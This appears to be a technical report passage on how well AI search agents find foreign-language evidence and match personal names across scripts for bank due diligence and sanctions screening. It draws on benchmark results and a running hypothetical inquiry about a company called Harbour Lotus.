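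Multilingual embedding models also varied widely in how much Chinese evidence they found. When Qwen3.6-35B used Multilingual-E5-large, the search returned 26.6% of the English evidence and only 0.3% of the Chinese evidence. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the search returned 27.9% of the Chinese evidence. A bank therefore cannot assume that a retriever marketed as multilingual will find Chinese documents for an English query.

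In the Harbour Lotus inquiry, a poor retriever would also bias the evidence. The Malay judgment spells the company's name in Latin letters, so a plain English search could find it easily but might never find the Chinese filing. The agent would then have a fraud conviction for a man named Nguyen Van Hung, but not the document that leads to the other man of that name, who probably controls the company.

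### Failing to find evidence and failing to use it

A wrong answer can mean that the agent never found the evidence or that it misread what it found. To separate the two, Lu and colleagues ran a condition called oracle retrieval, in which they gave the agent all the marked documents so it did not have to search. They did not include DeepSeek in this test. The figures below are the percentages of correct answers for the 70 questions with Chinese evidence and the 70 with English evidence.

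| Agent | Searching, English evidence | Searching, Chinese evidence | Given the documents, English | Given the documents, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4 | 51.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 42.9 | 15.7 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.0 | 5.7 | 92.9 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.9 | 8.6 | 91.4 | 80.0 |

When Qwen3.6-35B had to search, it answered 30 of the 70 questions correctly with English evidence and 11 with Chinese evidence. When it was given the documents, it answered 65 correctly in English and 64 in Chinese, so nearly all of this model's loss in Chinese came from search. Consistent with this, its evidence recall was 49.2% for English and 27.9% for Chinese.

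"Search" here includes the retriever and the agent's work in writing queries and deciding which results to pursue. Oracle retrieval also removes every misleading document. If an agent received the right Chinese page among ten English ones and ignored it, that would count as a search failure.

The OpenAI models had more trouble with reading. GPT-OSS-120B answered 65 questions correctly when given English documents and 54 when given Chinese ones. Qwen3.6-35B did almost as well in Chinese as in English, which may be because Qwen is a Chinese model. In Japanese, however, it answered only 73.9% of questions correctly with the documents supplied. A bank whose agent already has the right filing should still check that the agent can read it.

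Qwen3.6-35B was less accurate in languages with little training text, mainly when it had to search for the documents. Its accuracy when searching averaged 18.4% in the seven widely used languages other than English and 10.9% in the four African ones. When it was given the documents, the averages were 89.7% and 87.3%.

Lu and colleagues also tried translating the question and instructions into the language of the documents, so that the model would not have to switch between languages. This lowered accuracy with the documents supplied from 85.3% to 79.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 77.6% to 71.7% for GPT-OSS-20B. For these two models at least, an English-speaking analyst who already has the documents does better to leave the question in English.

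### Citations to the wrong documents

Agents also cited their sources less reliably when the evidence was in another language. With one language per question, the share of DeepSeek's answers that cited anything fell from 88.1% to 74.5%, and the share of its citations that pointed to marked evidence fell from 85.8% to 70.8%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the share of citations that pointed to marked evidence fell from 50.9% to 26.3%.

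Lu and colleagues looked at the 248 questions on which GPT-OSS-120B cited documents but none of the marked evidence. In 164 of them, the search returned none of that evidence, and the agent cited English documents on a related topic instead. In the other 84, the search returned at least one of the right documents, but the agent cited something else.

Citations to English pages that don't support the claim can mislead a reviewer, because they look like support and are easy to read. A report on Harbour Lotus might cite an English trade directory that describes the company accurately but contains nothing about who controls it. To catch the error, the reviewer has to check whether the cited page supports the specific claim.

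### How far to trust the Chinese figures

The overall drop in accuracy is fairly reliable because it compares results on the same 830 questions with the evidence in different languages. The figures for single languages are much less certain. Each comes from about 70 questions, and the Chinese and English groups contain different questions, so one group may have been harder. By a rough calculation, the 27-point difference for Qwen3.6-35B could plausibly be between 13 and 42 points. DeepSeek also scored nearly seven points higher on the 70 questions in the English group than on all 830 questions with English evidence, so those 70 may have been somewhat easy. Lu and colleagues ran each combination only once.

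The documents are translations, too. Experts rated a sample of the Chinese ones 4.8 out of 5 for accuracy, so major errors are unlikely to explain the drop. But GPT-5.4 had to choose characters for thousands of foreign names, and it may have chosen some forms that no Chinese writer uses, which would make those documents harder to find than native ones. On the other hand, a translated English article keeps the structure and assumptions of an English article, which a Chinese corporate filing lacks.

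The English documents around the evidence probably make XBCP harder than searching a purely Chinese register, where no English pages can outrank the evidence. They also make it a better model of an open web search. The test does not include Malay or Vietnamese, and results vary too irregularly across the other languages to estimate recall in those two. DeepSeek's recall, for example, was 70.5% in German, 56.9% in Chinese, 51.3% in Swahili and 40.1% in Japanese. The four agents tested are weaker than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may well find more of the evidence.

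### What improved the results

Lu and colleagues varied the retriever, the wording of the queries and the amount of reasoning. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentages.

| Change | Agent | All evidence in English | One language per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 to Qwen3-Embedding-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.1 → 64.7 | 17.5 → 42.3 |
| BM25 to Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Qwen3.6-35B | 21.7 → 38.6 | 5.2 → 18.0 |
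| Agent's reasoning added to the query | GPT-OSS-20B | 32.9 → 36.1 | 11.9 → 14.6 |
| Reasoning effort, low to medium | GPT-OSS-20B | 15.2 → 32.9 | 4.9 → 11.9 |
| Reasoning effort, medium to high | GPT-OSS-20B | 32.9 → 36.0 | 11.9 → 15.2 |

The better retriever helped most and was the only change that narrowed the gap between English and the other languages, though only for DeepSeek.

Adding the agent's reasoning to the query is a simple way to improve retrieval. Before each search, an agent typically writes a few sentences about what it has learned and what it still needs. The team added this text to the query and left the retriever unchanged. For example, the query "Lin Meihua shares" would also include the agent's suspicion that she holds them for someone else. Evidence recall rose by three points with one language per question, and the agent needed slightly fewer searches.

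At high reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B made about 29 searches per question, compared with two at low effort. With one language per question, its accuracy at high effort was 15.2%, the same as at low effort when all the evidence was in English.

Changing the agent made as much difference as any of these. With the same retriever and one language per question, DeepSeek's searches returned 53.8% of the evidence and GPT-OSS-120B's returned 28.9%. The two made a similar number of searches, so DeepSeek must have written better queries.

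### Searching in the language of the source

An agent can also avoid part of the problem by writing its query in Chinese. The query then shares words with the document, so even BM25 can find the document. This depends on a good translation. *Amharic-English Cross-Language Question Answering Using Statistical Machine Translation* (2026) notes that translating the query takes much less work than translating a whole collection. It adds that one mistranslated key term can ruin the search, especially in a short query with names or rare words.

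*Cross-Lingual Information Retrieval in Tetun for Ad-Hoc Search* (2026) measured this loss for Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste, by comparing queries in native Tetun with queries that Google Translate and language models had translated into it. Retrieval scores were up to 26 points lower for queries translated from English and up to 23 points lower for those from Indonesian. The loss in Vietnamese and Malay is probably smaller, because they have far more text on the web than Tetun and because the models tested included GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are old.

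*CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents searching the live web choose the right languages. Each of its 200 tasks describes people, places or organisations without naming them, and those the agent must identify have no usable English or Chinese name in Wikidata, the open database the team used to build the tasks. In one task, the agent must find the present name of the town from which officials ran a Soviet labour camp. When the team searched by hand, English and Chinese queries led to the wrong camps. A Latvian query about a veterinarian who died at the right one revealed its name, Vyatlag, and a Russian query with that name led to the town, Lesnoy. Agents found the answer in only nine of 30 runs. The Harbour Lotus inquiry has a similar structure, because the name needed for the Vietnamese search comes from a Chinese document.

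Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 69.7% of its answers correct, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worst, with 33.8%. About 66% of the classified errors came from runs that never searched or read in all the required languages. In most of those runs, the agent switched from its starting language but chose the wrong languages or stopped after only some of the right ones. Staying in English or in the language of the question accounted for under 6% of errors. In one such run, Claude Opus 4.8 made 439 queries, all in English, on a task that needed Persian, Russian, Turkish and Ukrainian, and got the answer wrong.

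In a typical correct run, a quarter of the queries were in the required languages, compared with 14% in a typical failed run. The first search in one of those languages also came sooner in correct runs, usually fourth rather than sixth. This fits the idea that searching in the source language helps, but some tasks may just make the right language more obvious. None of these studies tested the idea directly by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without an instruction to search in the source language. Because of how the team chose the tasks, finding the hidden names never requires Chinese, and the benchmark has no Malay or Vietnamese questions.

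Asking the question in a relevant language instead of English raised the share of runs that covered all the required languages by 15 percentage points, but it also raised the share that searched in a wrong language by 13 points. Accuracy hardly changed. Telling the agent which languages to search in is therefore more promising than translating the question.

For Harbour Lotus, such an instruction would be to search in Chinese for the Xiamen firm's registered name and for 代持, and in Vietnamese for Nguyễn Văn Hùng as well as 阮文雄. The agent needs this explicit instruction because Claude Opus 4.7 tends to try only one written form of a name.

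### Questions from the Chinese web

XBCP's Chinese documents were originally in English. For *BrowseComp-ZH*, Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) instead wrote 289 questions in Chinese about material on the Chinese web. They started from a fact, such as the title of a television drama, and described it indirectly, for example through clues about its actors. If the answer appeared on the first page of results from Baidu, Bing or Google, they made the question harder.

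The BrowseComp-ZH paper argues that translated English questions are a poor test of Chinese search. Information that an English speaker would find on Wikipedia or IMDb is scattered over Baidu Baike (an online encyclopedia), Zhihu (a question-and-answer site) and government portals. These sites name things inconsistently, and search engines often fail to index specialised pages. The same problems apply to corporate research, but only about ten of the benchmark's 289 questions concern policy or law, while 45 are about film and television.

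In April 2025, the best system on the Chinese benchmark, OpenAI's Deep Research, answered 42.9% of the questions correctly. Scores have since doubled. *Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists recent results beside those on BrowseComp, the English benchmark that inspired the Chinese one.

| Model | BrowseComp (English) | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.4% | 85.5% |
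| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 77.3% | 82.4% |
| Bathys 27B | 80.5% | 78.2% |
| GLM-5 | 75.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78.6% | 70.3% |

*Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) lists scores of 75.0% in Chinese and 64.1% in English for another Alibaba model. The two benchmarks have different questions, so a higher Chinese score does not mean that a model searches better in Chinese. The figures also come from different test setups. The questions have been public since 2025, so some answers may have leaked into training data. When Chen and colleagues measured DeepSeek's Chinese score themselves, they blocked pages that contained the benchmark. They list no BrowseComp-ZH scores for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

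Still, a model that answers 85% of these questions can clearly search the Chinese web when the question is also in Chinese. The same model answered 51% of XBCP's English questions whose evidence was in Chinese. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but the results suggest that the main difficulty is finding Chinese documents from an English question, and that a high score on BrowseComp-ZH is a poor measure of how well an agent does that.

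### When the agent finds nothing

Banks often want to hear that there is nothing to report. The value of that finding depends on how likely the search was to find a record if one existed.

Suppose that before a bank searches, there is a 20% chance that a damaging Chinese document about a customer exists. DeepSeek with the best retriever found about 57% of the Chinese evidence in XBCP. If an equally good search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 10%. With BM25, which found about 3%, it falls only to 19%, so the bank has learned almost nothing from the search. If the document were in English, where DeepSeek with the best retriever found 75% of the evidence, the chance would fall to 6%.

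A real screening search may well do worse than these figures imply. Every question in XBCP, CocoonBench and BrowseComp-ZH has an answer, so an agent that has found nothing has reason to keep looking. An agent checking a customer's background can reasonably stop when it finds nothing, because most customers have no criminal record. These benchmarks therefore do not measure how often an agent wrongly reports that no record exists. Web searches also cannot reach some records, because they are in court or company databases that have their own search forms.

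An agent that reports "no records found" should also list the sources it searched, the languages it used, and the forms of the name it tried. "No adverse records for Nguyen Van Hung" could be the result of a single English web search. If the agent also states that it did not search in Vietnamese or try the name in Chinese characters (阮文雄), the analyst knows which searches remain.

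## Matching names across scripts and spellings

Once an agent has found its documents, it must decide which ones concern the same person, a task called entity resolution. For Harbour Lotus, this means deciding whether 阮文雄, Nguyễn Văn Hùng and Nguyen Van Hung are one man, two or three. The best language models get about 98% of such decisions right on the largest public test. But nearly all the names in that test are in Latin letters, and smaller tests with other scripts or unfamiliar spellings found far more missed matches.

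### Blocking, comparing and clustering

The first step is *blocking*, which selects the pairs of records worth comparing. A million records form about 500 billion possible pairs, far too many to examine. The software therefore indexes features such as passport numbers, phone numbers and short runs of letters from names, and compares only records that share some of them. According to Smith and colleagues, this is how OpenSanctions, an organisation that combines sanctions lists and other public registers into one database, blocks its records. "Lin Meihua" and "Lin Mei Hua" share many runs of letters, so the software would compare them. 阮文雄 and Nguyễn Văn Hùng share none, so the software won't compare them unless another field links the two records or it converts one of the names first.

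In the second step, a program or a language model compares the two records in each pair. Simple programs count how many letters differ. Better ones also use dates of birth, countries and identity numbers.

The third step, *clustering*, uses the decisions about pairs to group records by person. If record A matches B and B matches C, the software usually groups all three, even if it never compared A with C. One wrong link can therefore merge two people's entire histories. Suppose two men have five records each. The matcher should reject all 25 pairs that combine a record from one man with a record from the other. If it wrongly accepts 1% of such pairs, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong link is 22%.

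Entity resolution can go wrong by merging two people or by splitting one. Merging would attribute another man's fraud conviction to the Harbour Lotus controller. Splitting would miss 阮文雄's connection to the freight company in Hai Phong. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a merging error in which "Y. Wang" appeared to be the most prolific scientific author of 2011, with 11 papers a day, because the record combined the work of hundreds of people.

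### Four spellings of 陳

Like 阮, the Chinese surname 陳 (陈 in simplified characters) has several Latin spellings, because speakers of different languages pronounce it differently. A woman named 陳美玲 could appear in any of these forms:

| Language | Typical place | Spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | Mainland China | Chen Meiling |
| Cantonese | Hong Kong | Chan Mei Ling |
| Hokkien | Singapore, Malaysia | Tan Bee Leng |
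| Vietnamese | Vietnam | Trần Mỹ Linh |

One person can have several of these spellings. A director who is Chan on her Hong Kong identity card may be Chen in an English translation of a mainland company filing. The same spelling can also stand for different surnames. Tan is usually 陳 for someone from Singapore but 谭 for someone from Shanghai.

Much screening software relies on edit distance, the number of letters one must add, remove or replace to turn one name into another. Dividing this by the length of the longer name and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. The table applies this score to 陳 and to Muhammad, often abbreviated as Mohd in Malay records.

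| Names compared | Can they be the same name? | Edits | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Chan | Yes | 1 | 0.75 |
| Chen, Tan | Yes | 3 | 0.25 |
| Chen, Tran | Yes | 3 | 0.25 |
| Chen, Cheng | Usually not | 1 | 0.80 |
| Muhammad, Mohd | Yes | 5 | 0.38 |
| Muhammad, Mahmud | No | 4 | 0.50 |

No similarity cut-off works here, because one low enough to accept Chan also accepts Cheng and still misses Tan and Tran. A list of known equivalents would find Chan, Tan and Tran, but 陳 is so common that it would also match many other people.

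Regulators expect banks to match names across different scripts and spellings. Singapore's regulator now requires banks to consider names in different scripts, nicknames and aliases, according to *Singapore AML overhaul*, an article in the trade publication RegTech Analyst. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA, 2018) tested banks' systems first with exact copies of sanctioned names and then with altered ones.

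### Chinese names in pinyin

Pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, merges many names that look different in characters. "Wang Wei" can be 王伟, 王威 or 王维. In a study by She and colleagues, 65,241 physics papers from a Chinese database had 81,177 distinct author names in characters but only 68,601 in pinyin, a drop of 15%.

The team then tried to work out which papers belonged to the same person. Its rules treated two authors with the same name as one person if they shared a co-author or an institution, if one had cited the other, or if their papers were very similar. The team applied these rules separately to the original Chinese records and to a version with pinyin names and machine-translated abstracts. For 87% of the people identified in the Chinese records, the rules assigned exactly the same papers in the pinyin version.

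Two native speakers checked 80 pairs. All of the rules' merges were correct with characters, and 95.3% were correct with pinyin, which corresponds to two wrong merges out of 43. The rules found about 80% of the true matches in both versions. She and colleagues conclude that the method works equally well in either script and that characters fully prevent wrong merges.

The evidence is too weak for either conclusion. All 80 pairs came from authors whose names were identical in Chinese characters. The check left out pairs such as 王伟 and 王维, which become identical only in pinyin and are where pinyin should cause the most errors. Forty correct merges are also too few to rule out an error rate of several percent. Even when the characters match, two different men can both be named 王伟.

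Still, the drop in distinct names is a good reason to keep the characters. If a bank's system stores only "Lin Meihua", an analyst cannot tell whether the filing named 林美华 or 林梅华.

### Vietnamese names without tone marks

Nguyễn is by far the most common Vietnamese surname, and Văn is a traditional middle name for men. A match on "Nguyen Van Hung" is therefore weak evidence of identity, and would be even if the name kept its tone marks. *The 80-year development of Vietnam mathematical research* (2020) lists mathematicians without tone marks and has at least four separate entries for Nguyen Van Minh, only one of which includes a year of birth. Readers have to tell the others apart by their research fields, the dates of their papers or, in one case, an abbreviation after the name.

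Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, counted how often dropping the marks makes different Vietnamese place names identical. Before a reform in 2025, Vietnam had 10,035 wards and communes, the smallest administrative units. Without marks, 17.5% of them had the same name as a unit that is spelled differently with marks. The figure for personal names may differ.

Vietnamese writers also follow two conventions for placing tone marks, so the same word can be spelled *hòa* or *hoà*. Standard Unicode normalization reconciles different ways of storing the same letter, but not these two spellings, so the software needs an extra rule to match them.

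Name order also causes errors, because Vietnamese puts the family name first. Phong shading, a well-known computer graphics technique, is named after Bùi Tường Phong, but Phong was his given name. *The Life and Legacy of Bui Tuong Phong* (2024) reports that his daughter confirmed this and added that the family uses Bui Tuong as its surname because Bùi alone is so common. A database that takes the last word as the surname would file Nguyễn Văn Hùng under Hung.

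### Malay names and fathers' names

Most Malays have no family name. A man's own name comes first, then *bin* ("son of") and his father's name. A woman's name uses *binti* ("daughter of") instead, as *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) explains. Malaysian Indian names may use A/L and A/P in the same way. If a form has a "surname" box, Ahmad bin Ismail may enter his father's name, Ismail, while his own children may enter Ahmad.

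Some matching programs ignore word order, which helps with Vietnamese names that a clerk has reversed. With Malay names, these programs can mistake a father and his son for the same person. "Ahmad bin Ismail" and "Ismail bin Ahmad" contain the same three words, so they get a perfect score, although the first is Ismail's son and the second is Ahmad's.

Arabic names also vary in spelling. Muhammad may appear in Malay records as Mohamad, Mohamed, Mohd or Md. Older software often groups names with Soundex, a code for how a name sounds, but *Cross-Language Personal Name Mapping* (2014) notes that Soundex's inventors designed it for English names. Soundex gives Muhammad the same code as Mahmud, a different name (M530), but gives the abbreviation Mohd the code M300.

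A language model can learn a naming system from enough examples. In *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on names from Indian customer checks. They taught it first to divide a name into its parts, then to decide whether two names matched. For example, "Rajesh So Hari", meaning Rajesh, son of Hari, should not match a customer called Hari. On 50,000 pairs, the trained model was right 99.0% of the time, compared with 85.4% for GPT-4o given a few examples in its prompt and 57.4% for edit distance.

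The records contained only names, so the result shows that the model can tell whether two names are forms of the same name, but not whether two customers called Rajesh Kumar are the same man. A version for Malay would need its own labelled examples, and no comparable test of Malay or Vietnamese personal names seems to exist.

### OpenSanctions Pairs

The largest public test of matching on sanctions data is OpenSanctions Pairs, which Smith and colleagues built from OpenSanctions' own records. It has 755,540 labelled pairs, covering about a million records of people, companies, ships and official positions from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. OpenSanctions' analysts judged two-thirds of the pairs, and the labels for the rest followed automatically from those judgments. For example, when analysts merge two records of a politician, the two records of that politician's post merge as well.

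The usual measure for such a test is F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of accepted pairs that are true matches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The older matcher that OpenSanctions had used in production is a formula with 18 inputs, such as the similarity of the names and dates. Its F1 score was 91.3%, but a program that accepted every pair would score 87.0%, because 76.9% of the pairs are true matches. GPT-4o did best, with 99.0%. The table gives F1 and the two kinds of error, as percentages of all pairs, for the matcher and six of the nine language models.

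| System | F1 | Wrongly merged | Wrongly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | 91.3 | 14.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 99.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 97.8 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97.5 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5 | 0.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 95.2 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

All nine language models made fewer wrong merges than the rules, and all but one missed more true matches. Smith and colleagues describe these as opposite failures, with rules merging too much and models missing matches between scripts, but only three of the nine models had more missed matches than wrong merges. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano had almost the same F1, but a bank that switched from one to the other would replace most of its missed matches with false accusations.

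OpenSanctions set its matcher to accept pairs on slight evidence because analysts would check them afterwards. An agent that acts on matches without such a check would need a stricter setting.

### What the average can hide

Only 3.83% of the pairs are cross-script, with one name in Latin letters and the other in a different script. GPT-4o got 1.62% of all pairs wrong. If all those errors were on cross-script pairs, its error rate on those pairs would be 42%. Its missed matches made up 0.7% of all pairs, so it missed matches on at most about 18% of cross-script pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 got 6.7% of all pairs wrong, so it could have been wrong on every cross-script pair and still had the same overall accuracy.

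The true rates are surely lower than these upper limits. However, Smith and colleagues report that the language models' mistakes were concentrated in names in different scripts and small discrepancies, such as dates one day apart. The error rate on cross-script pairs is therefore probably well above the average. The full dataset contains about 29,000 of these pairs, enough for a separate score, but the team did not publish one.

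Chinese, Japanese and Korean names together make up 0.40% of the records, or about 4,000 out of a million. Most of the cross-script pairs involve Cyrillic. Vietnamese and Malay names use Latin letters, so the count by script does not show how many there are.

Blocking had also removed the hardest cases before the analysts saw them. If a Chinese record and an English one shared no indexed feature, blocking never paired them, so no system could lose points for failing to match them.

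The mix of pairs in an investigation also differs from the mix in this dataset, where three out of four are true matches. The instructions told the models to answer that two records matched unless they found a contradiction. That default is sensible for merging lists that overlap heavily, but dangerous when a name is common. If the Malay judgment had given no year of birth, a model with these instructions could have found no contradiction and wrongly attributed the fraud to Hùng.

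GPT-4o accepted about 3.9% of the pairs it should have rejected in OpenSanctions Pairs. If an agent with the same error rates checked 10,000 pairs of namesakes, of which 100 were true matches, it would accept 99 true matches and 386 false ones, so four out of five accepted matches would be wrong. The share might be lower in practice because the dataset's non-matching pairs are hard cases that survived blocking, but an F1 of 99% does not rule out such a result.

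### The same names in Devanagari and in Latin letters

*Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil and colleagues, October 2026) isolates the effect of script on name matching. The team collected 601 pairs of names from Wikidata in which both names belong to one person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym. Each name has an established form in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. The team asked models whether the two names belonged to the same person and changed only the script. For every true pair, they included a false pair that combined names of two different people, nearly always of the same occupation.

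When asked in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 35.1% of the true pairs when both names were in Latin letters and 8.5% when both were in Devanagari. It rejected more than 99% of the false pairs in either script. Part of the difficulty is that a model may not know a writer's pseudonym. But even among true pairs whose names were nearly identical in Latin letters, Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 32.1% when the names were shown in Latin letters and 10.8% when they were shown in Devanagari.

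The language of the question also mattered. With an English question, the model accepted 56.3% of true pairs when both names were in Latin letters and 28.2% when both were in Devanagari. When one name was in each script, as is usual in sanctions screening, it accepted 61.3% or 66.0%, depending on which script came first. This model therefore did worst when neither name was in Latin letters, not when the scripts were mixed.

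Much of the loss came from where the model drew the line between yes and no. A language model computes a score for each possible answer, and here it answered yes if "yes" had the higher score. In Devanagari, true pairs usually got higher scores than false ones, but most still fell short of a yes. Gopal and colleagues added a constant to the score, chosen on a separate set of names, and tested the result on 120 people with the question in Marathi:

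| Both names in Devanagari | True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 5.8% | 0.8% | 0.525 |
| Shifted threshold | 80.8% | 5.0% | 0.879 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true pairs accepted and the share of false pairs rejected, so random guessing scores 0.5. The improvement is large, but the model also accepted six times as many false pairs, which matters when most candidates are namesakes. To use this method, a bank would need access to the model's scores and a set of labelled names in the same script.

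Using the established Latin spelling of each name reliably helped, but converting names to Latin letters automatically did not. The five automatic methods produced the established spelling for at most 4.5% of names, so the model was usually given an unfamiliar name in Latin letters. Similarly, an agent that converts 阮文雄 to Ruan Wenxiong gets a readable name, but not the one Vietnamese sources use.

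Other models had different weaknesses. With Marathi questions and Devanagari names, Gemma-2-2b accepted 91.8% of true pairs but rejected only 25.2% of false ones. Mistral-Small-24B accepted 14.3% of true pairs in Devanagari and 40.1% in Latin letters. Sarvam-M, a model of the same size adapted to Indian languages, accepted 75.2% and 82.0%, but it also accepted about a third of the false pairs in Devanagari. Gopal and colleagues repeated the test with 374 pairs in Malayalam, a script from southern India. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 5.3% of true pairs in that script, compared with 48.8% in Latin letters.

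All five models are small and far weaker than the best current ones, and both scripts are Indic. Chinese characters represent sound much less directly than either script, and Chinese has far more training text. A bank therefore cannot use the 8.5% figure to predict how Claude Fable 5.2 would do on Chinese names. The finding about thresholds is more likely to apply to other models and scripts, and is a reason to test each script separately.

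### Screening tests with company names and Turkish spellings

In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, tested how well language models match entries on the US sanctions list with small variations written by GPT-4o. Banks make this kind of comparison every day. Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Amazon's Nova Pro produced on average 92% fewer false alarms than the best conventional method and found 11% more true matches, but they were more than 10,000 times slower. Sending them only the uncertain cases cut the running time by 45% without reducing accuracy.

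These results cover organisations and street addresses in ten countries: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and six in western Europe. Allen and Hatfield left out personal names because the list contains many phonetic transliterations, which they considered beyond the scope of the study. They note that Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common original languages on the list. The 92% is therefore good evidence that company-name variants such as "Ltd" and "Limited" can be matched, but it provides very little evidence about personal names such as Nguyễn Văn Hùng.

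In November 2026 Huyut published a test that covers transliterated personal names. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, set the hypotheses and success criteria before running it. The test used 7,103 entries from the British and EU sanctions lists and 12,200 invented customers. Some of these customers were listed people under another form of their name, with 200 customers for each form. The first stage was an ordinary search for similar spellings. Huyut then added an embedding model, which can also compare names in different scripts.

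| Form of the customer's name | Found by spelling (%) | With embeddings added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 100 | 100 |
| Different word order or a missing part | 100 | 100 |
| Typing errors | 99 | 99.5 |
| Turkish spelling of a Cyrillic name | 90.5 | 96 |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic name | 69 | 74 |

A typical Arabic example is Abd al-Rahman, which becomes Abdurrahman in Turkish. Embeddings helped more with Cyrillic names, probably because the list often includes the original Cyrillic form. Malay also has its own spellings of Arabic names, so the Arabic results are the closest evidence for Malay customers, though Malay spellings may differ more or less from those on the lists.

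In the second stage, three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 Flash Next and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) decided which alerts to clear. Huyut compared them with a simple rule that cleared a customer only if their date of birth conflicted with the one on the list. For every 1,000 customers screened, the rule sent 24.4 innocent ones to an investigator, while the models sent between 0.6 and 16.9. But the models cleared 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed persons whom the search had found.

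Huyut decided in advance to count a model as safe if its miss rate was shown to be less than two percentage points above the rule's. All three models passed, but Huyut then discovered that a programming error had given 21 of the listed persons the wrong dates of birth. The rule had correctly cleared them because their dates conflicted, but the analysis had counted them as misses. Without those 21, the rule missed nobody and the models missed 1.6% to 2.2%. The upper ends of the confidence intervals were between 2.5% and 3.2%, above the two-point limit, so none of the models met the standard.

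The models failed for different reasons. DeepSeek mostly treated small date differences as conflicts, although the policy explicitly allowed such differences. Gemma mostly treated names with a changed word order or a typing error as different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen correctly described the name and date as compatible but cleared the person anyway. Huyut suggests using ordinary code to compare the dates and the model to judge only the names, but has not tested this combination.

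For Turkish spellings of Arabic names, the spelling search was a much bigger problem than the models. Out of 100 people with these names, the search missed 31. A model reviewing the other 69 would miss one or two more at its average error rate. A bank that bought a better model without improving the search would still miss almost as many people.

### Evidence beyond the name

When two people have the same name, comparing spellings can't separate them. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, tested this with people from the Mongol world, whose names survive in several scripts and systems of transcription. In five cases, two different people had the same name, such as two women called Oghul Qaimish. Given only the names, five models got all 25 decisions wrong. With a short description of each person from historical sources, they got 24 right and declined to answer once.

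Five cases are very few, but the difference is too large to be chance. More text did not always help. Qwen3-8B correctly separated ten pairs when given only the descriptions, but wrongly merged them when also given the names. An agent could compare two records with and without the names, and check them again if the answers differ.

OpenSanctions now uses descriptions in its own work. According to its *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), one language model proposes whether to merge two records and another checks for evidence against the proposal. If they disagree, a person decides. In one case, the first model proposed merging two records of a Chinese politician that had names in the same characters, the same month of birth and the same ethnicity. The second flagged the merge because one record listed the Ningxia delegation to the National People's Congress and the other listed the Gansu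 delegation. The models have also made mistakes, such as treating it as doubtful that a defence minister could later become prime minister, and OpenSanctions has not published error rates for the new system.

In the Harbour Lotus inquiry, the best evidence beyond the name is the address in Hai Phong, which appears in both the Chinese filing and the Vietnamese registry. But an administrative reform changed Vietnam's addresses on 1 July 2025. Phan and Nguyen report that it reduced 63 provinces to 34, abolished districts, and replaced 10,035 wards and communes with 3,321. An address in Bến Nghé ward, District 1, Ho Chi Minh City is now in Sài Gòn ward, Ho Chi Minh City.

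Language models often give the old version. Phan and Nguyen found that only 20 of 67 models showed clear knowledge of the reform. When asked which province an old address was in, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of cases, though some did far better when the question included a date after the reform. New wards were harder to identify, and even when the question mentioned the reform, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right ward 65% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 46% and GPT-6 40%.

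An agent should therefore convert addresses with the official table rather than from memory. Some addresses will still be ambiguous, because the reform divided 441 old wards between two or more new ones. If the Xiamen firm filed its documents before July 2025 and the registry has since updated its records, the two addresses will look different even though they refer to the same building. An agent that compared them as text would discard its best evidence that 阮文雄 and Nguyễn Văn Hùng are the same man.

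## Whether stated confidence can be trusted

Suppose an agent reports with 90% confidence that 阮文雄 and Nguyễn Văn Hùng are the same man. A bank that gets thousands of such answers can't check them all, so it may accept those above a chosen confidence threshold and send the rest to a reviewer. The share of answers accepted is called coverage. The bank probably has most of its test cases in English, so it may set the threshold using those and apply it to every language. In a November 2026 test of 25 models, accuracy fell about twice as much as confidence did outside English, so thresholds set in English let through more errors in every other language.

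### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

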